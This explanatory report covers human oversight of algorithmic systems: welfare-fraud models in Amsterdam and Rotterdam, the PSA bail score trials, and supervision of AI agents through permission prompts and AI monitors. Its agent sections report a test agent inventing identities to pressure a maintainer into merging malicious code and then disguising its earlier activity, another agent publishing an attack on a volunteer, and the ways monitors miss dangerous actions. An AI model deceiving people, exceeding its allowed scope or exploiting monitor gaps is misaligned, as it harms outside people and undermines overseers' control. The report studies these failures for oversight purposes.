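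In the MASAI trial, radiologists with AI support found more cancers with far fewer readings, which suggests that programmes can also use second readers more selectively. But the AI both chose which images got a second reader and marked suspicious areas, so the trial can't separate the benefit of choosing images from that of adding a different kind of checker.

### Two officials and a bribe

The reviewers in these studies wanted to find errors. Governments and companies also use a second person to prevent deliberate wrongdoing, which they call the four-eyes principle. Adding a layer again appears to help, because if one official accepts a bribe with probability p, two independent officials who must both agree accept it with the lower probability p².

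In *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab*, Schikora (2011) found that pairs of officials took part in more corrupt deals than single officials, although either member of a pair could have blocked any deal. In his game, one player could offer a bribe, and an official could accept it and return a favour that cost the public more than the two of them gained. In some versions, two officials decided together. If they disagreed twice, they could exchange messages for a minute, and if they still disagreed, the honest choice took effect. Their messages suggest that the profit motive crowded out concern for the public. Pairs were also better at working out that a briber would pay again if they cooperated.

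Later experiments gave mixed results. *How Do Intermediaries Affect the Effectiveness of the Four-Eyes-Principle?* (Fan, Ying and colleagues, 2019) found that a second official reduced corruption because bribers were less certain of success, but the benefit disappeared when a go-between knew the lowest bribe the officials would accept. *Do two bribe less than one?* (Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch, 2019) found that requiring two people on the briber's side had no effect in a single round, but led to smaller or fewer bribes when the game was repeated.

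These are laboratory games with small stakes, so they can't settle how real officials behave. They do show that a veto gives little protection if the two people who hold it have the same incentives and can talk each other into a decision. Two caseworkers who share a monthly target have this problem even if no one bribes them. Using a second reviewer from an office with no stake in the target would bring the chance of failure closer to the formula's p².

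### Which of the seven layers overlap

The developer's internal tester and an outside auditor can be close to independent. They have different employers, and an auditor who writes new tests and reads the data directly will probably miss different faults. Most of this advantage disappears if the auditor relies on the developer's test set and documentation, as auditors still largely do, according to Brundage and colleagues.

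An appeals officer is also fairly independent of the caseworker, because the applicant can bring new evidence, but appeals correct only wrongly high scores.

Other pairs overlap much more. The same engineers often check the data and the training run, and neither check tests whether the labels are correct. The developer's release tests and the city's tests before deployment will overlap if both use the same published test set, so the city should test on its own cases. Monitoring also depends on the caseworkers. The analyst works with thousands of cases rather than one, but counts only the fraud that caseworkers and investigators recorded, which leaves out any fraud in the 19,000 applications they never read. Reviewing a random sample of those applications would help the city more than adding a second analyst.

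Later layers of review cannot fix a wrong aim chosen at the start. Suppose the city wanted to find fraud but trained its model to predict overpayments, because those are what its old files record. Many overpayments are honest mistakes by people whose hours or rent change every month. The model flags such a person, the caseworker finds a real overpayment and approves the investigation, the analyst reports that the model is accurate, and the appeals officer confirms that the city paid too much. Everyone has done their job correctly, but the city still spends its investigations on people with irregular work, because the reviewers were only asked to check whether the output met the aim, not whether the aim was right.

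The people who chose the labels at the data layer were the ones who could have noticed the problem. A later reviewer may notice it too, but can help only if they have the authority to send the system back. Gaube and colleagues include changing the task itself among the interventions available to systemic oversight. For example, a city could ask its analysts once a year whether the model still predicts the right thing, and let them stop the model if it doesn't.

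### The cost of another layer

Every layer also adds mistakes, and these accumulate. In the earlier example, 200 of the 1,000 flagged applicants had wrong scores, and caseworkers caught 75% of them. Suppose the caseworkers also wrongly released 5% of the 800 who were rightly flagged. A second caseworker, equally accurate and fully independent, then reviews everyone the first did not release, and a third reviews everyone the second did not release.

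| Caseworker | Wrong flags corrected | Right flags wrongly released |
|---|---|---|
| First | 150 | 40 |
| Second | About 38 | 38 |
| Third | About 9 | 36 |

The second caseworker does about as much harm as good, unless the city thinks an honest person's six-week wait is worse than an unnoticed fraud. The third does mostly harm. Each layer leaves fewer errors for the next to find, so by the break-even rule, each needs a lower false override rate than the one before to be worth having. The table leaves out the prevalence effect, which would probably make the later caseworkers do even worse.

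The second caseworker would also need up to 608 hours a year at 45 minutes per file. If files wait a week in each queue, two extra layers add a fortnight to an honest applicant's wait. In hospitals, Westbrook notes, patients can wait longer for pain relief or antibiotics while one nurse looks for another, and the second check itself takes six to nine minutes. *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites an older comparison that found 2.12 errors per 1,000 medicines with double-checking and 2.98 without. Combining these figures, which come from different hospitals, gives well over 100 hours of nurses' time for each error prevented. That may be worthwhile for chemotherapy but is hard to justify for vitamins.

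Staff also find ways around checks that slow them down. Norman adds this to Sagan's three reasons and observes that the most dedicated workers are often the ones who do it, because they want to get the work done. A caseworker who knows that a family can't pay its rent may ask a colleague to approve the file unread, and the records will still show two reviews.

Having several reviewers can also make it unclear who is responsible, since each can blame the others when something goes wrong. Gaube and colleagues recommend giving each person who shares oversight explicit goals and responsibilities. For the city, this could mean that one caseworker is responsible for the decision and the second only for a named check, such as whether the income figures match the payslips.

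## What happened when public bodies combined openness with human review?

Few public bodies have published a decision-making system, had people check it at several layers and let outsiders study the results. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, notes that few independent evaluations cover public systems in use. Two of the best-documented cases are a welfare model in Amsterdam and a risk score that American judges use when they set bail.

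### Smart Check, layer by layer

When someone applies for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker decides whether to send the application to investigators, who can demand bank statements, summon the applicant and visit their home. By the city's figures, more than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model to replace the caseworker's first screening. Officials hoped to investigate fewer people, find errors more often and save €2.4 million a year. They also wanted to avoid a repeat of the national childcare-benefits scandal, in which the Dutch government used an algorithm and wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud. The fullest account is Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by the newsroom Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper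 Trouw.

At the data layer, the city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, so it could learn any bias in how caseworkers had chosen or judged them. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes two further problems. The city admitted that its label, "investigation-worthy", was open to interpretation. More than half of the training cases carried that label, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice.

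The city chose an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that is fairly easy to read and shows how much each characteristic adds to the score. The model used 15 characteristics, including an applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can reveal ethnicity indirectly. Applications that scored above 0.56 received further checks.

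Lighthouse Reports asked for the code and documents in January 2023. In other investigations it had fought for over a year to get such material, but Amsterdam complied at once and shared several versions of the model. Data protection law prevented the city from sharing applicants' records, so it ran the journalists' tests itself and returned only totals for each group. The journalists had to take these totals partly on trust, and the city could not exactly reproduce all of its earlier results. Lighthouse Reports found no sign that anyone had altered the numbers.

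The city also consulted widely. Its data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project, but the Participation Council, a 15-member committee of welfare recipients and their advocates, did not. The council's objections led the city to use fewer characteristics and to drop age. But in March 2022 the council wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and that the city should stop it. The council considered screening everyone with an algorithm "disproportionate" because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city went ahead anyway. A city guide, openresearch.amsterdam's *Guidelines for citizen participation on AI*, now lists the project as an example of participation and praises the council's "valuable input", without mentioning that the council wanted the project stopped.

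*Researchworthiness*, the Municipality of Amsterdam's entry in a public register, describes a process in which three employees would handle each application the model flagged. The first would check whether the application deserved an investigation, the second would investigate, and the third would make the final decision. Staff had training and written instructions against trusting the model too much. They could also refer applications the model had not flagged, so they could catch cases it missed as well as those it flagged wrongly.

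### What the bias tests found

Before using the model on anyone's live application, the city ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts reinvestigated those that it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports gives these results for the original model:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
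| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who did not warrant investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |

The model treated Dutch applicants worse by the second measure and non-Dutch applicants worse by the other three. The city chose the third measure to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly. That aim was reasonable, but the measure was an odd way to assess it. The figures imply that about 53% of the Dutch applicants and 40% of the non-Dutch applicants did not warrant investigation. If the city had lowered the non-Dutch figure in the third row to match the Dutch figure of 13.7%, a non-Dutch applicant who did not warrant investigation would still have had about a 34% chance of being flagged, compared with 26% for a Dutch applicant.

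By the city's measure, the model was also nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. The city then ran the same test on its caseworkers, which few organisations do, and found that they were biased too, but against Dutch nationals and women.

The team corrected the model by reweighting its training data. Among past applicants who had deserved investigation, the team gave more weight to those with a Western nationality and less to those with a non-Western one. It did the reverse among applicants who had not deserved investigation. The retrained model learned a weaker link between a non-Western background and a suspicious application, even though nationality was not one of its inputs.

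Reweighting nearly closed the gap between nationalities in wrong flags, and internal tests suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the gap in the second measure grew, as expected when fairness measures conflict. Applicants with children also fared worse. The city had not tested for this, and the journalists discovered it later.

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned that a model could be fair to migrants overall but unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in certain postcodes. There are too many such combinations to test every one, and bias is harder to tell from chance in smaller groups.

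### The live pilot

In the spring and summer of 2023, the city piloted the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 new applications. Sources differ on the exact months.

| Who screened the applications | More often wrongly flagged, by nationality | More often wrongly flagged, by sex |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| Original model | Non-Dutch, by 30% | Men, by 14% |
| Reweighted model, on the earlier applications | Neither, or nearly so | Men |
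| Reweighted model, in the live pilot | Dutch | Women, by 22% |

The model also flagged more people for investigation than the old process had, although the city had built it to flag fewer, and its flags were hardly more likely to be right. Lighthouse Reports blames a cut-off score that was too low, which makes sense because more than half the cases in the model's training data deserved investigation. The city could have fixed that by raising the cut-off.

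Nobody has explained why the bias reversed, and part of the reversal may be chance. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 16% of all applicants, about the rate in the table of fairness measures. A 22% gap would then mean it wrongly flagged about 141 women and 115 men, which is not quite enough to rule out chance by the usual standard. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted another 12 months of testing. More data could have settled the matter, but the city would have had to collect it from real applicants without being able to say that the model was "definitely" not discriminating, as de Koning put it.

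In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, stopped the pilot. The city estimates it spent about €500,000 on Smart Check, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

### Did the checks work?

One reading is that the checks worked. Tests without real-world consequences exposed the first bias, the city limited the live trial to a few months, and an official with the authority to stop the system did so. Many of the reviewers described in earlier sections lacked either the information or the authority to do the same. Jiahao Chen, an AI ethics consultant, told the journalists that finding a solution takes trial and error, and that the errors are a cost "you have to pay".

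On the other reading, the city spent four years following nearly every recommendation for responsible AI and still did not get a fair system. The Participation Council had asked it to stop 20 months earlier. Elisabeth IJmker, a member of the city council, thought the money could have paid for more staff to talk to the people the city was trying to reach.

The city's checks prevented a flawed model from screening every welfare applicant for years. But they did little to make welfare decisions fairer, because the city went back to caseworkers whom its own test had found to be biased. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, called the decision "a bit like no decision". The city promised a report on human bias in the process, but by June 2025 it had postponed it several times. The city could have kept using its bias test on caseworkers after dropping the model.

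The Municipality of Amsterdam's register entry, last edited in September 2025, correctly lists Smart Check as out of use. But it still includes claims from before the pilot that the model assesses applications better than staff do and treats most groups more equally. It does not include the reason the city stopped.

### Rotterdam's model

Rotterdam had used its own welfare-fraud model without such checks, and told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether the model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately. The city agreed to show journalists the model's structure and, according to Global Voices' *Undertones* (2023), accidentally included the training data. With these, the journalists found that the model was biased against women, parents and people who were not native Dutch speakers. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* adds that the model ranked people partly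 on their clothing and fluency in Dutch. Rotterdam eventually suspended it.

Outside access mattered much more in Rotterdam than in Amsterdam, where the city had found the main biases itself. But Rotterdam released the most useful material by mistake, and without it the journalists would have had a much harder time working out how the model treated different people.

### A published score for bail decisions

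The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is a formula that estimates how an arrested person will behave if released before trial. It uses the person's age and eight facts about their criminal history, but not race or gender. It produces one score from 1 to 6 for the risk of missing a court date, another for the risk of a new arrest, and a yes-or-no flag for the risk of violent crime. The factors are public, and anyone with the criminal record can work out the scores by hand. Each jurisdiction uses its own rules to turn the scores into a recommendation, which the judge may ignore.

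Because the formula is public and the same everywhere, researchers in several states have tested it on local records. APPR's *PSA Research*, a list compiled by a project that helps courts use the PSA, summarises their work. Most studies that report a standard measure of accuracy give a score between 0.61 and 0.68, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Findings on race are mixed. In Kane County, Illinois, some measures favoured Black defendants and others favoured white defendants.

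APPR argues that the consistency of these studies should give courts confidence in the PSA. It also reports that places usually released more people after adopting the PSA, without an increase in crime or missed court dates. But most of these places introduced other reforms at the same time, so the studies can't show what the PSA itself contributed.

### The Dane County trial

Researchers from Harvard's Access to Justice Lab and their colleagues ran a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) describes the design. A court employee numbered cases in order of arrival, and the number determined whether the commissioner, who acts as judge at a first hearing, received the PSA. The commissioner then either released the person on a signature bond, which requires no payment, or set cash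 bail.

Measuring whether the PSA made these decisions more accurate is difficult, because nobody can observe how a person given cash bail would have behaved on a signature bond. Randomisation offers a way around this, which Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, worked out. Let H be the share of all arrested people who would stay out of trouble on a signature bond. Some of them get one, and the rest receive cash bail unnecessarily:

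unnecessary bail = H − (released on a signature bond and stayed out of trouble)

The share of people who would stay out of trouble if released is unknown, but randomisation makes it the same, on average, in both groups. If 60% of people are released and stay out of trouble without the PSA, and 58% with it (invented figures), the PSA has raised unnecessary bail by 2 percentage points, whatever the unknown share is. The opposite error, releasing someone who then gets into trouble, can be observed directly.

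The team applied this to interim data on 1,891 first arrests. The commissioner's decision differed from the PSA's recommendation in 30.1% of cases without the PSA and 24.5% with it. The share of people given cash bail stayed at about 25%, so the PSA changed who got cash bail rather than how many did. It did not significantly change accuracy, either overall or among white, non-white, male or female defendants.

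Automatically following the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) would have led to worse decisions than the commissioner made. When the two disagreed, the PSA's recommendation was usually harsher, and following it would have imposed unnecessary bail on substantially more people. A large language model also did worse than the commissioner.

The final results are similar. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) found that the PSA moved decisions modestly towards its recommendations. Among people with a score of 5 for new crime, 45% received a signature bond when the commissioner had the PSA, compared with 58% when the commissioner did not. But 28% of defendants in the PSA group and 27% in the other group were accused of a new crime, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The PSA also did not significantly affect violent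 crime, missed court dates, days in jail or racial fairness.

Griffin and colleagues offer two likely reasons. The PSA did not distinguish risky defendants well in Dane County, and bail seems to deter very few people. They estimate that only about 5% of defendants would misbehave on a signature bond but not on cash bail. If so, even a perfect score used by a perfect judge could have prevented little crime by changing bail, though it could still have spared people unnecessary bail. Inspecting the formula would not have revealed this limit, because it came from the bail decision that the formula was meant to inform.

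The county began supplying the PSA to commissioners for all defendants in custody on 3 January 2020, as Dane County Criminal Justice Council's *End of randomization on PSA used during pre trial initial appearance* (2019) had announced. This was four years before the trial's final report. The trial found no harm from the PSA, so the early start probably hurt few people. In Amsterdam, by contrast, officials had said in advance that they would end the project if the bias remained.

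### The same score in Utah

A second randomised trial shows that the score's effect depends heavily on the people who receive it. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) analysed 9,855 cases from four Utah counties, where judges decided from paper files without a hearing. These judges were much harsher than the PSA, whereas in Dane County the PSA had been harsher than the judges. The Utah judges released 18.3% of people with no cash bail when they decided without the PSA, and 23.6% when they had it.

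Imai and colleagues then found that whether judges did better with the PSA depends on how harmful one considers each outcome. Decisions made with the PSA look better the more harm one attributes to cash bail. If one considers cash bail much less harmful than a new crime, the data are often inconclusive about whether judges did better with or without the PSA. The researchers varied the harm assigned to each outcome for illustration and left the choice to officials.

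They also criticise risk scores in general for predicting only what will happen if nobody intervenes. Two defendants with the same score may need different treatment, because cash bail would prevent a crime in one case and make no difference in the other. Cash bail can even lead someone to commit a crime they would not otherwise have committed.

### What publication and review contributed

Publication let outsiders check the authorities' claims. Journalists confirmed Amsterdam's bias figures and found the problem with parents, and researchers across the United States tested the PSA. But in both cases, the most important findings required records of what happened to people, which only the authorities held. The joint investigation appeared 19 months after Amsterdam stopped the pilot, so it could not have caused that decision. The prospect of criticism may have contributed, however. Groot Wassink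 later told the city council that if the pilot had shown enormous bias, other parties "would have rightly criticized me".

Amsterdam's investigators rechecked flagged applications before the pilot, which gave the city the data for its bias tests. The published figures count the model's wrong flags, but not how many of these the first employee stopped before an investigation began. In Dane County, commissioners spared people unnecessary bail that following the PSA alone would have imposed. Vaccaro and colleagues found that people who outperform an AI system usually do better still with its help, but the commissioners did no better with the PSA. It may have given them too little new information.

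Publication and review could not settle which error is worse. In Utah, that judgment can determine whether the PSA counts as an improvement, and in Amsterdam, the choice of fairness measure determined which bias the city tried to remove. More data would have clarified the consequences of each choice but would not have shown which one to make.

Whether to use such a system at all is a separate question. Tests for accuracy or bias could not have answered the Participation Council's objection. De Zwart asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied. A court can sometimes settle the question. In 2020, judges in The Hague found a national Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud unlawful because it violated the right to private life. Otherwise, the decision is political. Amsterdam's elected council learned about Smart Check only in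 March 2023, the month officials planned to start the pilot, and IJmker felt that the city was informing council members rather than asking them to vote.

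## Can people oversee AI agents that take many actions on their own?

Smart Check and the PSA produced one score per case and a person decided what to do with it, whereas an agent carries out a whole task. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines agents as AI systems with tools that let them act, for example by running code or sending messages. If the city had an agent prepare each flagged application for an investigator, the agent would open the file, compare the payslips, look up the address, write to the employer and summarise its findings.

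A caseworker would find an agent's work much harder to check than a score. The agent might take hundreds of actions on one file, and any of them could go wrong. Some actions reach people outside the city government, and nobody can take back a letter that tells an employer about a fraud inquiry. The caseworker would also learn about the work mainly from the agent's summary, which could leave out a failed step. To check the summary, the city would need a log kept by its computers rather than by the agent.

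### Why nobody can approve every action

Suppose the agent takes 300 actions per application and a caseworker needs 20 seconds to check each action (both invented figures). For 1,000 applications, that makes 300,000 actions and about 1,670 hours of checking. A caseworker could review the same applications properly in 750 hours without the agent.

Most actions don't need this attention. Anthropic sampled nearly a million actions by its business customers' agents and estimated that only 0.8% were irreversible. At that rate, the caseworker would have 2,400 actions to approve and could review them in 200 hours at five minutes each. But the estimate relies on Claude's reading of each action, and nearly half the actions came from software engineering, where mistakes are unusually easy to undo. For an agent that writes letters, the share of irreversible actions would probably be higher.

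### What users do when an agent asks permission

The best figures on how people supervise agents come from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. By default, it used to ask users for permission before running a command or changing a file. Users accepted 93% of these requests according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

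Most commands are harmless, so users could approve nearly all of them even if they read each one. Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, and takes this as a sign that they read plans more carefully than commands. That may be right, but users can also reject a plan because they prefer another approach.

In an experiment, Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. They caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Some of that decline may reflect who reaches 50 requests, since people who click quickly see more of them. But the prevalence effect would predict low detection when one request in dozens is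 dangerous.

The testers worked in an artificial environment with nothing of their own at risk, and Anthropic was arguing for a product that asks for approval less often. Developers guarding their own company's database might do better, but they would have to block several times as many of the commands to match the automated check that Anthropic tested on the same set, which blocked 89%.

Many users had already stopped approving actions one by one. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission requests switched off. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude run without asking in about 20% of sessions, and people with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work between a user's messages) compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each action (being "in the loop")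 to monitoring the work and stepping in when needed (being "on the loop").

Anthropic argues from this that experienced users haven't necessarily given up oversight, and that requiring approval of every action would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The tester results support the second claim, but the first is less certain. 32% of interruptions were to supply missing context or a correction, and 17% were because Claude was slow or doing too much. An interruption shows that someone was watching, but not that they would have noticed a dangerous command. People were also less involved in the hardest tasks, taking part in at most 67% of actions, compared with 87% for the simplest.

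### Checking less often

One alternative is to ask for approval only when an action is risky. Claude Code's newer "auto mode" lets the agent read and search files, and edit those inside the project folder, without approval. The edits are allowed because programmers keep a history of every change and can reverse it. A second AI model checks nearly every other action and can block it. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent has to go back to the user. The city's agent could look up addresses without approval but leave every letter for a caseworker to send.

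Limits on access are stricter. An agent confined to a sandbox, an isolated part of a computer, can't damage anything it has no access to. Without access to mail, the city's agent can't send a letter, however badly it misjudges the case. Such limits are among the few safeguards here that could come close to a guarantee, but they also make the agent less useful, and someone has to configure each new permission correctly.

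With monitoring, software tracks the agent's activity and alerts a person when something looks unusual. The agent works at full speed, but the alert may arrive after it has already acted, for example by sending a letter.

Finally, people can review the finished work. Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels* describes programmers who give an agent a bounded task and then judge the result by evidence the agent can produce, such as passed tests and screenshots. This works well for code, which a reviewer can test before anyone uses it, but poorly for letters the agent sends, because the recipient reads them before the reviewer does.

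Finished work often goes unreviewed even when review is possible. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests, or proposed code changes, written by agents on the hosting site GitHub. It found that 61% received no review. Among those that were reviewed, 59% had only AI reviewers and 10% had only human reviewers.

In projects where the sample included pull requests from both agents and people, a human reviewer took part in about 30% of cases for each group. Agents' work received a review of any kind slightly more often than people's (71% compared with 65%). The main difference was in what the human reviewers wrote. About 26% of their comments on agents' work were instructions to an AI tool, such as a request to fix an error, compared with under 2% on people's work. Many of the remaining comments may also have involved little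 checking, since Duma and colleagues counted a bare "thanks" as human review.

### The AI Security Institute's incident

In July 2026, agents being tested by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, acted against real people on the internet. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge with seven models. In each run, an agent had to get through a simulated network to reach a target, such as a protected piece of data. AISI found 19 actions outside the test's scope, spread across ten runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

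In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the maintainers, the people who decide which changes to accept, and invented several identities to pressure one of them to approve the code. After someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. A member of the public who was suspicious of another piece of the agent's code opened it in an isolated environment, where it could do no damage. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

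The test conditions were unusually permissive. AISI had allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse to measure what the models could do at their most capable. Nobody had told the agents not to deceive people. In some runs, mistaken instructions also made the challenge seem unsolvable within the intended limits, but agents broke those limits in other runs where the instructions were correct. Ordinary users don't get these models in this configuration, so the results can't show how often agents would behave this way elsewhere.

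AISI's oversight was weak in the layer where it mattered, because it had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation as it ran. The unsanctioned activity began on 25 July. On 28 July, general security software alerted staff to unusual data leaving a test machine, and they stopped every run within an hour. AISI concluded that several of the attempts came close to succeeding and failed because of "human vigilance rather than a technical barrier". It has since started adding real-time monitoring and tighter network controls, and checking that each task can be solved as intended.

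Outside experts drew different lessons. Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, said in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* that "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks", and that talk of rogue AI can hide the human decisions behind the incident. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which studies deceptive AI, was more worried by the models themselves, because agents from several developers had taken routes that nobody authorised. Later evidence supports both views. *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model continued despite information that its targets were real, and that Anthropic called this "a serious failure of alignment". When Anthropic replayed the situation with newer models, they began the same attack far less often. However, *New AISI Report Details How GPT-6 Astra Turned CTF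 Challenges* (Gooding, 2026) describes similar attempts by a newer OpenAI model, though against simulated projects.

The maintainer succeeded at a task that most of Anthropic's testers failed, but the two jobs were quite different. The testers were answering one more routine request from their own tool. The maintainer was reviewing a finished proposal from strangers, could refuse it without losing anything, and had reason to be wary, because fake accounts had also successfully pressured the lone maintainer of xz, another open-source project.

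### The load on volunteer maintainers

Maintainers can only be vigilant if they have time to read the contributions they receive, and agents have made contributions much easier to produce. A pull request "can be generated in seconds" (GitHub, 2026), but checking it can still take hours.

In *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026) searched 10,000 popular projects for pull requests that maintainers had marked as "slop", meaning low-quality AI output. The monthly number rose from 62 in January 2026 to 342 in May and stayed near that level through July. Maintainers merged few of them, and only 14% of the people who submitted them disclosed using AI.

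All of these came from just 76 projects, and two of those received 42% of the total. The count is surely too low, since many maintainers close bad proposals without labelling them, but part of the rise may come from more maintainers adopting the label. Raskin and colleagues also cite a study of 294 projects, which found that pull requests increased in 2025 while the share that maintainers accepted fell. The acceptance rate for one-time contributors fell relative to everyone else's.

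Miguel de Icaza, who maintains a library for building terminal programs, has seen AI contributions improve. He estimates that 80% of the pull requests he receives involve AI. In de Icaza (2026), *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions*, he writes that early AI fixes covered up symptoms without solving the underlying problem, but that over the past year they have mostly landed "in the right ballpark". The newer fixes are more useful but perhaps no quicker to review, because a nearly correct fix needs a closer reading than an obviously bad one.

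Some projects have stopped accepting outside code. *From Policy Documents to Closing the Gate* (Shigeoka, 2026) reports that the web browser project Ladybird closed public pull requests on 5 June 2026. The drawing tool tldraw closes them automatically. Its founder has no objection to AI-written code, which his own team produces, but tldraw questions why a project would want outsiders to write code now that writing it has become the easy part. codenote's *How OSS Contribution Policies Changed in Response to AI Slop* reports that Jazzband, which maintained 84 Python projects, announced that it was shutting down. GitHub has added settings that let maintainers restrict pull requests or turn them off.

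Anyone can still read the code of these projects and change their own copy, but outsiders who find a flaw have one fewer way to get it fixed for everyone. Curl, a widely used download tool, also ended its bug bounty, which had paid $86,000 over six years for reports of security flaws. RedMonk, an analyst firm, blames a flood of AI-written reports. Raymond's argument for open source relied on users who notice problems and report them. InfoQ (2026) describes a model by economists who expect agents to reduce such reporting too, because developers who let an agent choose and assemble open-source packages don't read the documentation or report bugs.

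Other projects remain open to contributions but require a person to take responsibility for them. Matplotlib, a library for drawing charts with about 130 million downloads a month, requires a human in the loop who can show that they understand the change. In February 2026, one of its volunteers closed a pull request from an agent of unknown ownership. The agent then published an article attacking him, as he describes in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (The Shamblog, 2026). Such cases are rare, but they make refusing a contribution riskier than it used to be. Agents may also have overwhelmed RubyGems, the service that distributes code for the Ruby language. *OpenAI Investigates Report Linking AI Agents to RubyGems Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that researchers traced a May attack on the service to OpenAI's agents. The maintainers had to suspend new accounts, and OpenAI was still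 investigating in September.

### AI monitors

Some maintainers now use agents to handle the flood of contributions. Latent Space describes teams of agents that sort contributions, reproduce the reported bug, write a fix and review it before a person accepts the result. Similarly, in auto mode, one model checks another's actions.

Such monitors can read far more than people can. After four incidents in its own cybersecurity tests, Anthropic had Claude review 9.2 million transcripts that a simpler scan had picked out. One person spending a minute on each would need about 92 working years. Claude found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. This result is reassuring, but such a review can't reveal a kind of incident that Claude doesn't recognise.

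A monitor can also make a person's job easier by raising the share of real problems among the cases they see. In Anthropic's earlier tests, the checker in auto mode missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions from real sessions and wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary ones. Suppose agents take 10,000 actions, ten of them dangerous. At those rates, the checker would flag about eight dangerous actions and 40 harmless ones. A person who reads only the flagged actions would not see the other two dangerous ones, but would find a real problem in about one of every six actions they read, instead of one in 1,000, so they should be less prone to the prevalence effect.

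Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constant requests for approval, but he worries more about malicious instructions hidden in the material an agent reads. Anthropic commissioned an outside company to test several agents against such attacks. The attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol 19% of the time with full access and 6% with OpenAI's automatic reviewer. None of the 720 attempts against Claude models in auto mode succeeded, but only 0.09% succeeded without it, so most of the protection comes from the models rather than from auto mode.

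The checker in auto mode is itself a Claude model, so it may make the same mistakes as the agent. Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, the checker had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up" some work without meaning that it could overwrite the project's history. In such cases, the agent had presumably misread the request in the same way. Anthropic hides the agent's explanations from the checker so that they can't influence its decision, but this doesn't prevent mistakes that both models would make.

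Testers from another organisation can find some of these gaps. Apollo Research attacked the checker with invented cases, and the miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic improved it. A monitor from a different developer might help for the same reason, though these tests didn't measure how much.

A person could serve as the second check instead, but the experiment with paid testers suggests that this adds little if the person has to approve every action. Anthropic's published totals imply the following split:

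| | Automated check blocked the command | Automated check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers and the automated check together would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 commands, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the check alone. The testers caught 5% of the commands that the check had missed, compared with 15% of those it had blocked, so the two tended to miss the same commands. Anthropic still recommends that people review an agent's actions themselves when the agent makes high-stakes changes to live systems. That can work only if there are few enough of these actions for someone to read each one properly.

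## Who oversees a model that anyone can download?

Anthropic could change how Claude Code asks for permission, and count how often users agreed, because people use Claude through a service that the company runs. A developer that publishes its model's weights can't control or monitor the copies people download. Anyone can run a copy on their own computer, alter it and keep its outputs private. The proposal's two halves, openness and human oversight, therefore conflict, because the download that lets outsiders inspect the weights also lets them use the model without any reviewer.

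### What the developer loses at release

Once people have downloaded a model, its developer can no longer monitor how they use it, update their copies or withdraw them. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) describes these options as "lost permanently". Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) write in *Beyond the Binary* that open-weight models come with "no undo button". A developer that keeps its model closed can still open it later.

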